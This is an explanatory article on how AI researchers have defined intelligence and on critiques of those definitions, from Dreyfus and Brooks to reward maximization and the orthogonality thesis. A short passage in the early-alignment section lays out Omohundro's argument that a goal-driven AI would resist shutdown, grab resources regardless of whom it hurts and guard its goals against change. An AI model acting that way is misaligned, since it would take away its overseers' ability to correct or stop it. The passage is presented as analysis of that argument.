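# Calls for AI researchers to change their definition of intelligence, for capability and for alignment

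## What a definition of intelligence does in AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that behave intelligently. Its researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, so in practice they rely on a working definition, which is whatever they take intelligence to be when they choose problems, build systems and judge success. Since the 1960s, critics, many of them AI researchers themselves, have argued that the working definition of their time is wrong and that the field should extend, revise or drop it. The earlier critics mostly thought it was holding back the development of more capable machines. Many of the later ones worry about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people affected by them want or would endorse. They argue that machines built to the working definition will not act that way.

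IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, counts as a success under one definition of intelligence and scores very low under another. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) sums up the prevailing definition, that a system is "intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives". Deep Blue achieved its objective of winning at chess, and Russell lists it among the field's successes. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) instead define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is any system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions in them. Deep Blue scores very low on their measure because it can only play chess. They point out that if someone changed the rules, Kasparov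 would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. They even rank it below a crude program that would be hopeless at chess, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked after each observation, picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

The two definitions lead to different research, even when the facts about the machine are agreed. A team that holds the first can pick one hard task, build a specialized system for it and count wins. Under the second, a team has to collect many unlike tasks, stop its engineers from retuning the system between them, and report how well it does across all of them. The first team would count work on Deep Blue's chess-specific parts as progress, while the second would consider it nearly irrelevant.

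Koen Holtman (2021) writes in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* that modern AI researchers usually equate intelligence with the ability to pick actions that efficiently maximize a reward, and general intelligence with the ability to maximize any reward that someone might supply. He calls this definition very productive for the field's own goals, since it gives researchers a clear number to improve on benchmarks. It also leaves somebody else to write a good reward function, the rule that scores how well a learning system is doing. In ordinary software projects, one team works out what the computer should do, which means dealing with people who want different things, and another team makes the computer do it. Mainstream machine learning treats the reward function as the complete statement of what the system is for. Holtman adds that when he has nudged technical experts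 towards the job of writing one, the vast majority have ignored, countered or deflected him. This is his own experience and not a survey, but it is what one would expect from a field that measures success only once the reward function is in place.

### From rational action to reward

Russell traces the prevailing definition to Aristotle, who held that people take an end as given and deliberate only about the best way to reach it. In the seventeenth century the theologian Antoine Arnauld extended this to uncertain outcomes by proposing that one should choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a bet that pays 100 francs with a probability of 30% is worth 30 francs. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, the value that an outcome has for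 the person concerned, so the same 100 francs can matter more to a beggar than to a banker.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern turned these ideas into a theorem in the twentieth century. They listed conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet. One is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. They then proved that any agent whose preferences meet all the conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The usual argument for accepting the conditions is that agents who break them lose out. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the example of someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person will travel in circles,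 paying for every leg and never ending up better off by their own standards.

When AI emerged in the 1940s and 1950s, some researchers tried to copy human thinking. Russell reports that rational action won out as the definition of intelligence, and he calls the resulting practice the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. A route planner, for example, gets a destination and the travel time for each stretch of road, and searches for the fastest route. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from trial and error, gets a reward function and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the expected total. Control theorists, statisticians and economists set up their problems in much the same way, which probably helped the definition win, since AI researchers could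 borrow existing mathematics. Russell tells this history as an opponent of the standard model, because he thinks people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly. His account runs directly from Aristotle to reinforcement learning and very likely leaves out some less direct developments.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

The verbal definition leaves open how to compare a system that does one thing brilliantly with one that does many things passably. Legg and Hutter tried to settle this with a formula. They began with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, extracted the recurring features, and looked for a mathematical version that would apply to people, dogs and programs.

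Their setting is an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent sends back an action, and so on. The goal enters only through the reward. Legg and Hutter chose this because an experimenter cannot explain a task to a rat in words and should not assume that a machine understands language either, whereas rewards work on both. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

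$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The terms mean the following.

- π is the agent, which for this purpose is just a rule that gives the probability of each next action, given everything that has happened so far. The formula places no conditions on what goes on inside.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
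- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- 2 to the power of minus K(μ) is the weight of that environment in the sum. Every additional bit of complexity halves it.

The environments in E need unequal weights, because E is infinite and equal weights would not have a finite sum. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to build in Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. They argue that intelligence tests already reward people for using it. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that expects simple patterns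 will do well in simple environments, which carry most of the weight.

Suppose there were only two environments: A, which takes 2 bits to describe and has a weight of 1/4, and B, which takes 5 bits and has a weight of 1/32. A specialist performs perfectly in B but scores zero in A, while a generalist does fairly well in A and poorly in B.

| | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
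|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A (2 bits) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Environment B (5 bits) | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.031 | 0.206 |

The generalist scores more than six times as high, and the specialist can't catch up by improving at B because it is already perfect there. Deep Blue is in the same position as the specialist. The rules of chess take far more than 5 bits to write down, so even a perfect record at chess adds almost nothing to the sum.

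The word "expected" also matters, because it means that Legg and Hutter measure the quality of a choice given the evidence and exclude luck. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player answers "yes", but who will shoot anyone who answers "yes" in the thirteenth round. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "no" in that round and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because nothing the player had seen gave any reason to avoid it.

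Nobody can calculate the score of a real system, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter call this the main drawback and say that one can only approximate K. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is uncomputable for the same reason. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter reply that switching computers changes K by at most a constant, which is small for any reasonable choice. But a few bits matter when environments are simple, and simple environments dominate the sum. In the toy case, a computer on which A took 5 bits and B took 2 would reverse the ranking, giving the specialist 0.25 and the generalist 0.075. More recently, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejected the appeal to Occam's razor. If that is right, the weights need another justification, and it isn't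 obvious what that would be.

People still use the verbal version despite this. In *Position*, a paper for one of the main machine learning conferences, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) quote Legg and Hutter's sentence as an example of the field's understanding of intelligence as general competence. They put it next to leading companies' definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google DeepMind's scale counts an AGI as "competent" when it matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and under OpenAI's charter an AGI is a system that works with a high degree of autonomy and does most jobs of economic value better than people do. Each definition measures how well a system performs without testing whether the goals it serves are good.

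### "Reward is enough"

The boldest defence of the definition came from four reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". This goes further than the older reward hypothesis, the claim that one can express any goal as the maximization of a numerical signal. The lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022) trace that hypothesis to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton, claim that pursuing such a goal produces more or less everything that people call intelligence.

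Their argument starts from the environment. A squirrel whose only goal is to minimize hunger has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are, and mislead other squirrels about the location. It doesn't need separate goals for memory and social skill, because its environment is so complicated that a hungry squirrel without those abilities would do worse. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to recognize dirty dishes, and might even have to persuade small children to make less mess. They conclude that any behaviour that maximizes reward in a rich enough environment must show the abilities that the environment requires.

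They see two advantages in using reward over the usual practice of giving each ability its own objective. Reward explains why an ability exists. An animal, for example, distinguishes crocodiles from logs to avoid being eaten. Reward also explains how abilities come to work together, which had been a persistent problem for people who built them separately. Their main example is Go, which earlier researchers had split into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, each with its own formal treatment. DeepMind's AlphaZero received a reward of zero until the last move, then plus 1 for a win or minus 1 for a loss, and learned all of these as parts of one way of playing.

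The paper also considers alternatives, arguing that learning to predict observations gives a system no principle for choosing what to do, and that learning from human data may limit it to what humans already do.

The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that the best possible behaviour in a demanding environment includes whatever abilities the environment demands. This is hard to deny, but mostly because it is close to true by definition. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) makes roughly this complaint, calling the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objecting that its proponents repeat it where they should offer specific evidence. The second claim is more substantive: an agent that learns by trial and error would in practice acquire those abilities. Silver and colleagues present this as a conjecture. They don't guarantee how much experience such an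 agent would need, and their evidence comes from board games, Atari games and robots that learn to grip objects, which they admit are far narrower than the natural world. They also accept that some knowledge has to be innate. A squirrel starts life with a brain shaped by evolution, so it is a weaker example of what learning alone can do.

### The same definition in early alignment writing

Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects, to show that the choice of reward hardly matters. To collect pebbles very well, the agent might have to understand tides, invent tools, quarry stone, persuade people to help, and build a corporation. They see this as good news, since general intelligence could emerge from almost any reward. They use the word "orthogonal" to mean that whether intelligence emerges may have little to do with which goal the agent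 received.

Omohundro had reasoned in almost the same way thirteen years earlier and found the conclusion alarming. He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, and said his argument held whatever the system's goal or architecture. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it will act to prevent that. It plays better with more computing power and energy, so it will try to get them, and its goal gives it no reason to care whom it hurts in the process. It will also protect its goal from change, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess.

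Omohundro relied on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to argue that an AI that can modify itself would have an incentive to remove its own irrationalities, since others could exploit them, and that in the limit it would behave like the rational agent of economic theory. According to *AI prediction case study 5*, a later assessment of his forecast, the theorem shows that an agent whose choices do not fit any utility function can be exploited, but not that an AI will be driven to become an expected utility maximizer, which real agents can only approximate anyway. A good part of Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on his opening definition, in which the system already pursues a goal competently.

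In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) explicitly defines intelligence as something like instrumental rationality, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", without judging the ends. On that basis he proposes the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence and final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". According to the thesis, an agent at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so an extremely intelligent machine could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making paperclips.

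Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says that the thesis is about what is logically possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine any goal they liked.

The orthogonality thesis depends on what one means by intelligence. If the word included choosing ends wisely, an intelligent machine that cared only about paperclips would be impossible by definition. Bostrom recognizes this and sets the matter aside. He discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Bostrom says the man may be irrational but could still be superb at planning, which is what matters to someone who wants to know what a powerful system will do. *Orthogonality Analysis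 and Metaethics*, which defends the thesis, suggests replacing "intelligence" with "efficiency" because the word carries fewer associations. This seems like a good answer to anyone who thinks the danger goes away if we refuse to call the machine intelligent, but a weaker one to someone who thinks researchers should be building a different kind of machine.

### Two motives for changing it

By 2021, many of the people who feared general intelligence were using the same definition as the people who wanted to build it. Holtman, who names Omohundro and Bostrom as examples, finds this framing useful but thinks it has narrowed the debate too much. His proposals combine reward maximization with other components.

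In the same paper he says there is a general pattern in AI scholarship: authors call on AI researchers to "extend, update, or even fully abandon their current model of intelligence" so that meaningful progress becomes possible. He writes that historically authors made most of these calls to advance machine intelligence itself, and that they increasingly make them for the sake of alignment.

Holtman supports this with three recent examples. Russell wants to rebuild the foundations of AI around machines that are beneficial. Dario Amodei and colleagues want more work on a list of open safety problems in machine learning. Allan Dafoe and colleagues want scientists to think of AI as deeply social. Holtman doesn't count calls of either kind, and the passage gives no historical example to support the part of his claim about the past. The second example also fits poorly because, as he says himself,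 Amodei and colleagues do not ask for a shift in foundations, and a list of research problems is far from a new model of intelligence. His observation may well be right, but the passage presents too little evidence to make it more than an informed impression.

Testing it requires keeping the two motives apart. A capability-driven call comes from people who think the definition blocks progress towards more capable machines. An alignment-driven call comes from people who expect machines built to the definition to act against human interests. The same target can draw both kinds of call, as *Reward is enough* did within about eight months. The TechTalks article, published in July 2021, disputes that reward is enough for general intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022), which appeared in January 2022, addresses the same hypothesis out of concern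 for alignment. It criticises the reliance on scalar reward, a single number that has to stand for everything people want from the system. Some critics have both motives and don't always state the one they care about most first.

Four questions make the calls comparable:

- What exactly did the critic attack? It could be the definition itself, or only a method that happened to be popular among people who held it.
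- Why did the critic think it was wrong: because it would not produce capable machines, or because it would produce dangerous ones?
- What was to replace it, and was the replacement precise enough for someone to build a system or a benchmark on it?
- What would show that the call was right?

The last of these is much harder to answer for alignment-driven calls. If a capability-driven critic is right, work based on the old definition should stall roughly where the critic predicted, or machines built to the new definition should overtake it, and people can see either result within a few decades. An alignment-driven critic usually predicts harm from machines more powerful than any that exist at the time of writing. If the harm never comes, researchers may have listened, or the critic may have been wrong.

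## Dreyfus against intelligence as rule-following (1965)

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made one of the earliest calls to change the definition of intelligence for the sake of capability. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that AI had stalled because researchers took thinking to consist of explicit, rule-governed steps. He was teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) at the time. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), students there told him that computers had made the theories of knowledge in his courses obsolete. His brother Stuart worked for the RAND Corporation, a research organization, which then hired Hubert to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon criticized the resulting report vigorously, and RAND released it over their objections.

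### The rule-following model

Unlike Legg and Hutter, the researchers Dreyfus criticized included a view of how a system works internally in their idea of intelligence. Most of them worked in symbolic AI, which dominated the field until about 1980 and treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols by formal rules. Brey explains that a symbol, such as the word "dog", doesn't resemble what it stands for, and that the rules depend only on its form. A program can rewrite "P or P" as "P" without using the meaning of P. Digital computers manipulate symbols in this way, so anyone who accepted this model of thinking had good reason to expect that a computer could think.

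Dreyfus identifies two beliefs behind this confidence. The first was that a programmer could write any cognitive performance as a series of explicit steps. The second was that hard tasks differ from easy ones only in complexity, so a program that solved puzzles was already a small version of one that would understand English. The second belief probably mattered more in practice, because it gave researchers a reason to continue with whatever had worked so far.

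Newell and Simon also thought that people solve problems in much the way their programs did, and Dreyfus used their own data to attack this view. They had compared a person talking through a logic problem with the steps of their General Problem Solver, a program that repeatedly tries to reduce the difference between its current position and the goal. They found five discrepancies. At one point the person went back to correct an earlier step, and nothing in the program corresponded to that. But other researchers, such as Marvin Minsky at MIT, didn't need a program to work like a person as long as it got the results. To answer them, Dreyfus had to argue that explicit rules couldn't produce some of those results.

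### The evidence of stagnation

In a 1957 talk, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it from competing), discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

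With two years left, Dreyfus compared the predictions with the results so far. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a chess program that played legal but poor chess, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. In 1957, their Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the logical foundations of mathematics. Hao Wang's program proved all 52 in under five minutes without using heuristics, the rules of thumb that Simon considered the core of human problem solving. Newell and his colleagues' General Problem Solver, which followed in 1959, could solve puzzles, but in 1962 Newell admitted that most of the problems of organizing such programs remained at least partly unsolved.

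Machine translation was the most expensive disappointment. Five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on it in ten years. Researchers had quickly built mechanical dictionaries that translated texts word by word, but they still had no general way to choose a word's right meaning from context.

Dreyfus sees the same pattern everywhere. Early success on simple tasks leads to great optimism, and then little further progress follows. He compares the researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. His numbers show that prominent people had promised far too much, but not why progress was slow. Small computers, programming errors or a shortage of people would all have produced a similar record. Dreyfus's own explanation is that people have three abilities that no programmer had captured, and that these let people avoid the difficulties that stopped the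 programs.

### What the programs left out

Dreyfus's main example of *fringe consciousness* is a chess player whose spoken thoughts Simon had published. The player first notices that his opponent's rook has no defender, and only then works through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so the player can't have found the rook by consciously checking everything. Dreyfus doubts that he checked everything unconsciously either, because such a fast and accurate process could have carried on to the best move instead of stopping at the rook. He thinks the player is dimly aware of the whole board, as people are of a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. This awareness makes one part of the board look worth examining.

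Dreyfus illustrates the ability to tell the essential from the accidental with a program that Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed to plan solutions to logic problems. They sorted its twelve rules into eight essential ones, which make large changes such as turning "P or P" into "P", and four inessential ones, which make small changes such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program could then plan with the essential rules and fill in the details later. Dreyfus objects that the programmers had already done the part that took insight when they sorted the rules themselves. He thinks readers do something similar when they ignore grammatically possible readings of a sentence that are irrelevant to the situation.

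*Ambiguity tolerance* is the ability to settle a meaning only as far as the task requires. Dreyfus borrows an example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. A small boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer an encyclopedia of all such facts, because there is no end to them. Dreyfus adds that people often leave some vagueness in place. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when said to a child in a crowd, or staying within a mile when said to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and no one works out an exact distance in either case.

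Dreyfus also tried to show that the difficulties were permanent. Someone betting on a horse normally looks at its age, jockey and past results, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A computer could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss something that mattered. A second program could select the relevant facts, but it would have the same problem and need a third program, and so on. Interpreting language adds a circular problem, because the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words.

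On this basis Dreyfus divides intelligent activity into four classes.

| Class | What it involves | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Repetition; meaning and context don't matter | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
| Non-formal | Meaning depends on a situation that nobody has fully spelled out | Riddles, translating natural language, recognizing distorted patterns | None |
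| Simple formal | Explicit rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal | Explicit rules, but too many possibilities to check in practice | Chess, Go, proving theorems in harder parts of mathematics | Slight |

Dreyfus used the classes to argue against the belief that tasks differ only in complexity. If he was right, researchers could infer nothing about translation from success at checkers, and very little even about chess.

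### Papert's reply

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an angry and often funny MIT memo, Seymour Papert (1968) separates three claims that Dreyfus had conflated: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI was stagnating, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Papert grants that computers have limits but points out that people do too. A limit matters to researchers only if someone can say where it is, and he thinks Dreyfus's attempts to locate it are worthless.

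Dreyfus argued that AI had stagnated, but he took most of his examples from a 1963 anthology of some of the field's earliest work. Papert adds that the first chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of errors. He compares AI to aviation, whose pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later specialists might solve a problem in metallurgy without being able to build one. An outsider who counts only finished machines will mistake this specialisation for a lack of progress. That's a reasonable point, although researchers in a field that really had stalled could also use it to claim that their field was maturing.

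Papert's reply is strongest against Dreyfus's arguments from principle. He answers the argument that words and contexts depend on each other in a circle with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but a schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. He argues that a computer may miss the jockey's quarrel, but so will most people at the racecourse, so Dreyfus was comparing the machine with a superhuman gambler. Papert thinks Dreyfus repeatedly concluded that no method existed because he couldn't imagine one. He also notes that chess programs already picked out plausible moves before searching in detail, which is roughly the job Dreyfus gave to fringe consciousness.

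Dreyfus also had a poor sense of quantity. He wrote that a checkers program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves deep, and used this to distinguish checkers from chess. Papert puts the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven. Even with only five, there would be some 95 trillion sequences of twenty moves, which would take about three years to examine at a million per second. More importantly, Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the tiny machines of the 1950s. Papert's question of what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do turned out to be the right one.

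Yet Papert concedes that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with speech, images or text. He objects only that everyone already knew this and that Dreyfus had not explained it. The programs he cites in response solved algebra word problems and geometric analogies and interpreted drawings of blocks, all far easier tasks than translating an ordinary page of text.

### Chess, mathematics and common sense

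The first evidence against Dreyfus came from chess. Papert arranged for him to play a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter printed the game beside his paper's claim that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested that this had been a statement of fact, not a prediction, and the original sentence does read that way. But he had also put chess in a class of problems where he expected little from digital computers, and had suggested that the limit was near. That view was hard to reconcile with a program that played respectable tournament chess. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 contradicted it and fulfilled Simon's prediction, thirty years late.

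Brey partly defends Dreyfus. Chess has fixed rules and, in practice, a finite number of possible games, so a fast computer can search the promising ones, whereas medicine and economics don't consist of a finite set of moves. This defends Dreyfus's claims about everyday life but not his view of chess, since he knew that chess was formal and still thought programmers would fail because of its complexity.

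His doubts about mathematics have a similar history. Simon's deadline passed without a computer finding an important new theorem, and the geometry researcher Herbert Gelernter had also been wrong to expect interesting machine proofs in number theory by 1963. Dreyfus mocks a reviewer for celebrating a computer's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal as new, although the proof dated back to Pappus, around AD 300. Papert replies that no computer had produced that proof, and that people had found it by working through Minsky's proposed rules by hand. He adds that Gelernter's program had proved harder theorems, which Dreyfus didn't mention.

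Dreyfus's more general reason for doubt was that parts of mathematics are undecidable, meaning no procedure can settle every statement in them. But undecidability rules out only a method that always works, and Papert notes that people don't have one either. A program can still find many proofs, and by 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that had been open problems, some with proofs that software could check line by line. Those checked proofs alone show that Dreyfus put the boundary in the wrong place.

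Dreyfus did much better on common sense. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a ten-year project to write down more than a million pieces of everyday knowledge, such as the fact that unsupported objects fall. Success would have shown that programmers could supply common sense as explicit statements. Brey reports that by 2001 Cyc's knowledge base was on sale for tasks such as searching databases, but people no longer expected it to solve machine translation. The project failed in the way Dreyfus's argument would suggest, though one disappointing project can't prove that the approach is impossible. A system with a million facts still has to work out which of them matter in a given sentence.

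### Do neural networks vindicate him?

Today's language models are neural networks, which are large sets of simple processing units whose connections grow stronger or weaker as the network learns from examples. They handle the box in the pen correctly, though nobody wrote a rule about the size of toy boxes. This fits Dreyfus's view that people learn everyday skills from well-chosen examples and use them without consulting rules. He also quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would naturally work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

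But these networks run on digital computers, and Dreyfus had said that significant progress on language would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer. He accepted that if the brain obeys the laws of physics, a digital computer could in principle solve the equations that describe it. He set this possibility aside because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Neural networks avoided these problems by using units much simpler than real neurons and letting training find the connections.

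A defender of symbolic AI could point out that a network is still a program of explicit steps, since all it does is arithmetic. Dreyfus had already allowed for this. He notes that a computer can calculate step by step how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, even though the solution itself follows no steps. The people he was criticizing used "rules" more narrowly, for operations that a person might consciously perform, such as searching and sorting. A single multiplication inside a language model isn't a step of reasoning in that sense. So Dreyfus was largely right that hand-written rules would not capture everyday understanding, but wrong about what digital computers could do without them.

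His later forecasts have not been very accurate either. Brey reports that Dreyfus came to regard the assumptions behind neural networks as compatible with his own, but doubted that networks could generalize sensibly. For example, someone who has only eaten apples indoors knows that apples are also edible outdoors, but a network would need some basis for drawing that conclusion rather than a silly one. Dreyfus thought a network could match people at this only if it were as complex as a brain and had a humanlike body and something like a childhood. Language models learn mostly from text and can do a great deal without a body, though researchers still argue about how well they handle situations unlike their training.

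Neural networks are also a problem for Papert's view. He placed Dreyfus at one extreme and, at the other, romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organizing machines. Papert himself thought intelligence comes from a great deal of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, so a truly intelligent system would have to be large. He was right about size, but the systems that succeeded owe something to the self-organizing approach he opposed.

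### What Dreyfus wanted instead

Dreyfus complained that researchers were wasting their efforts. He judged the field by its own members' expectations and asked researchers to take stock before spending more time and money. In the comparison that gives the paper its title, alchemists produced beautifully coloured solutions for centuries but no gold. Physicists eventually turned lead into gold by working at the level of the atomic nucleus. Dreyfus never suggested that an intelligent machine would be dangerous or pursue the wrong goals.

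Dreyfus had a philosophical stake in whether machines could be highly intelligent. Papert quotes a 1967 article in which Dreyfus wrote that such machines would embarrass phenomenologists, the philosophers who start from lived experience and whose ideas he used. According to Brey, Dreyfus later worried that rule-based teaching software would lead people to undervalue intuition and see themselves as thinking machines. This concern about society came after the 1965 paper, and it was about the influence of systems that were too limited, not too capable.

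Dreyfus's paper gave researchers who accepted his argument very little to work on. He writes that they can do "Nothing directly toward building machines which will be intelligent." In the short run he recommends that people and computers work together. A chess player, for example, could spot the interesting part of the board and leave the computer to calculate the variations. In the long run he wants non-digital machines with the three human abilities, but he has no design for one. The closest he comes to a specification is a list of what a pattern recognizer must do, which includes coping with distorted examples and using context. Papert complained that he couldn't tell what a "form of information processing" was supposed to be once Dreyfus had rejected computers as a model for it. About two decades later, Rodney Brooks gave engineers more to work with when he built working robots based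 on a related criticism.

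## Brooks against intelligence as central representation (1987–1991)

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, shared Dreyfus's view that AI researchers had the wrong model of intelligence, and tried to show this by building robots that did without that model. His best-known attack, *Intelligence without Representation*, came out in 1991, but he had finished it by 1987, as he notes in a companion paper, *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991). Jordanous's *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes his complaint that "No one talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more". Brooks thought researchers had retreated into specialized subproblems, hoping the pieces would fit together one day, and that nobody yet understood intelligence well enough to know where to divide it.

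### Sense, model, plan, act

Brooks objected to a design he calls the sense-model-plan-act framework, in which perception produces a symbolic description of the scene, a central system reasons over the description to make a plan, and action modules carry the plan out. Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s, worked this way, as did the Stanford Cart and the French robot Hilare. Each built a two- or three-dimensional model of its surroundings, and its planner could then work from the model alone.

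These robots were extremely slow, even though they used the most powerful computers available and moved through simplified, mostly static environments. Most of the computing went into perception and building a model of the world, and fairly little into planning. The robots also coped badly with change. In some of Shakey's experiments, someone secretly moved a block, perhaps once in a run of many hours, and the robot could notice only later, if the change affected its current task. The Cart failed when the sun moved, because the shifting shadows caused errors in its estimate of its position. None of this discouraged people who worked on planning, because they could write the model by hand and work without a robot.

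*Intelligence without Representation* claims that at simple levels of intelligence, explicit models of the world get in the way, and that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, since the world is always up to date and contains every detail. Brooks also makes the much stronger claim that representation is the wrong unit for building the bulk of an intelligent system. Someone could accept that a robot insect needs no map and still think that most of human intelligence depends on internal models.

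Brooks supports both claims by arguing that his colleagues do the hard part themselves. Suppose a hungry person is sitting on a chair and can see a banana hanging out of reach. A planning program would receive this problem as a few symbols for the person, the chair and the banana, along with facts such as that people can stand on chairs. It would then only have to search for a sequence of actions. But real chairs vary in size, shape, material and softness, and no vision program of the time could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary pictures. The researcher had already picked out the three things that mattered and discarded the rest, a step Brooks considers the essence of intelligence.

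His other example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed bacterial infections using several hundred rules. Brooks writes that if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient's aorta had ruptured and the patient was losing a pint of blood a minute, the program would look for a bacterial cause. It has rules that mention patients but, unlike the doctor, doesn't understand what a patient is. MYCIN's designers could reply that they never meant it to handle ruptured arteries, and Brooks defends his own work in much the same way. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he points out that nobody blames a medical program for failing to climb mountains, and asks critics to give his robots the same latitude.

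Brooks also argues from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while humans have been writing for less than 5,000 years. He infers that language and reason must be "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". He considers the opposite reading, that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged, so AI should start with them. He replies that robots based on symbols performed worse than his. But the robots were compared on moving around, which his were designed to do, so the result is little evidence about language. The time evolution took is also a poor guide to how long engineers will need.

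Brooks prefers to treat intelligence as "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time", and says that it is in the eye of the observer. He doesn't offer a new formal definition, but he changes the test by asking researchers to build complete robots that work at roughly human speed in ordinary rooms, while visitors walk through and cleaners move the furniture. He says "puzzlitis", the habit of proving a system's generality with the most obscure problem available, makes systems more complicated and less reliable.

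### How the layers work

In the traditional design, no single module produces any behaviour, so the robot does nothing until perception, modelling and planning all work. Brooks divided the robot by activity instead. In his subsumption architecture, each layer connects sensors to motors and does something by itself. Engineers test one layer on the real robot, then add another on top and leave the old one in place. Allen, his first robot of this kind, measured distances with sonar and had three layers:

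- The avoidance layer treats every sonar reading as a force pushing the robot away, which weakens with the square of the distance. It adds up the forces and, if the total is large enough, moves the robot in that direction. A separate reflex halts the robot if something is right in front of it while it is moving forwards.
- The wandering layer picks a random direction every ten seconds or so. It adds this direction to the forces from the obstacles, and the result replaces the avoidance layer's own command.
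- The exploring layer uses the sonar to look for distant places and chooses a heading towards one. This replaces the random direction, and the robot again adds the forces from obstacles before it moves.

With only the avoidance layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurry away.

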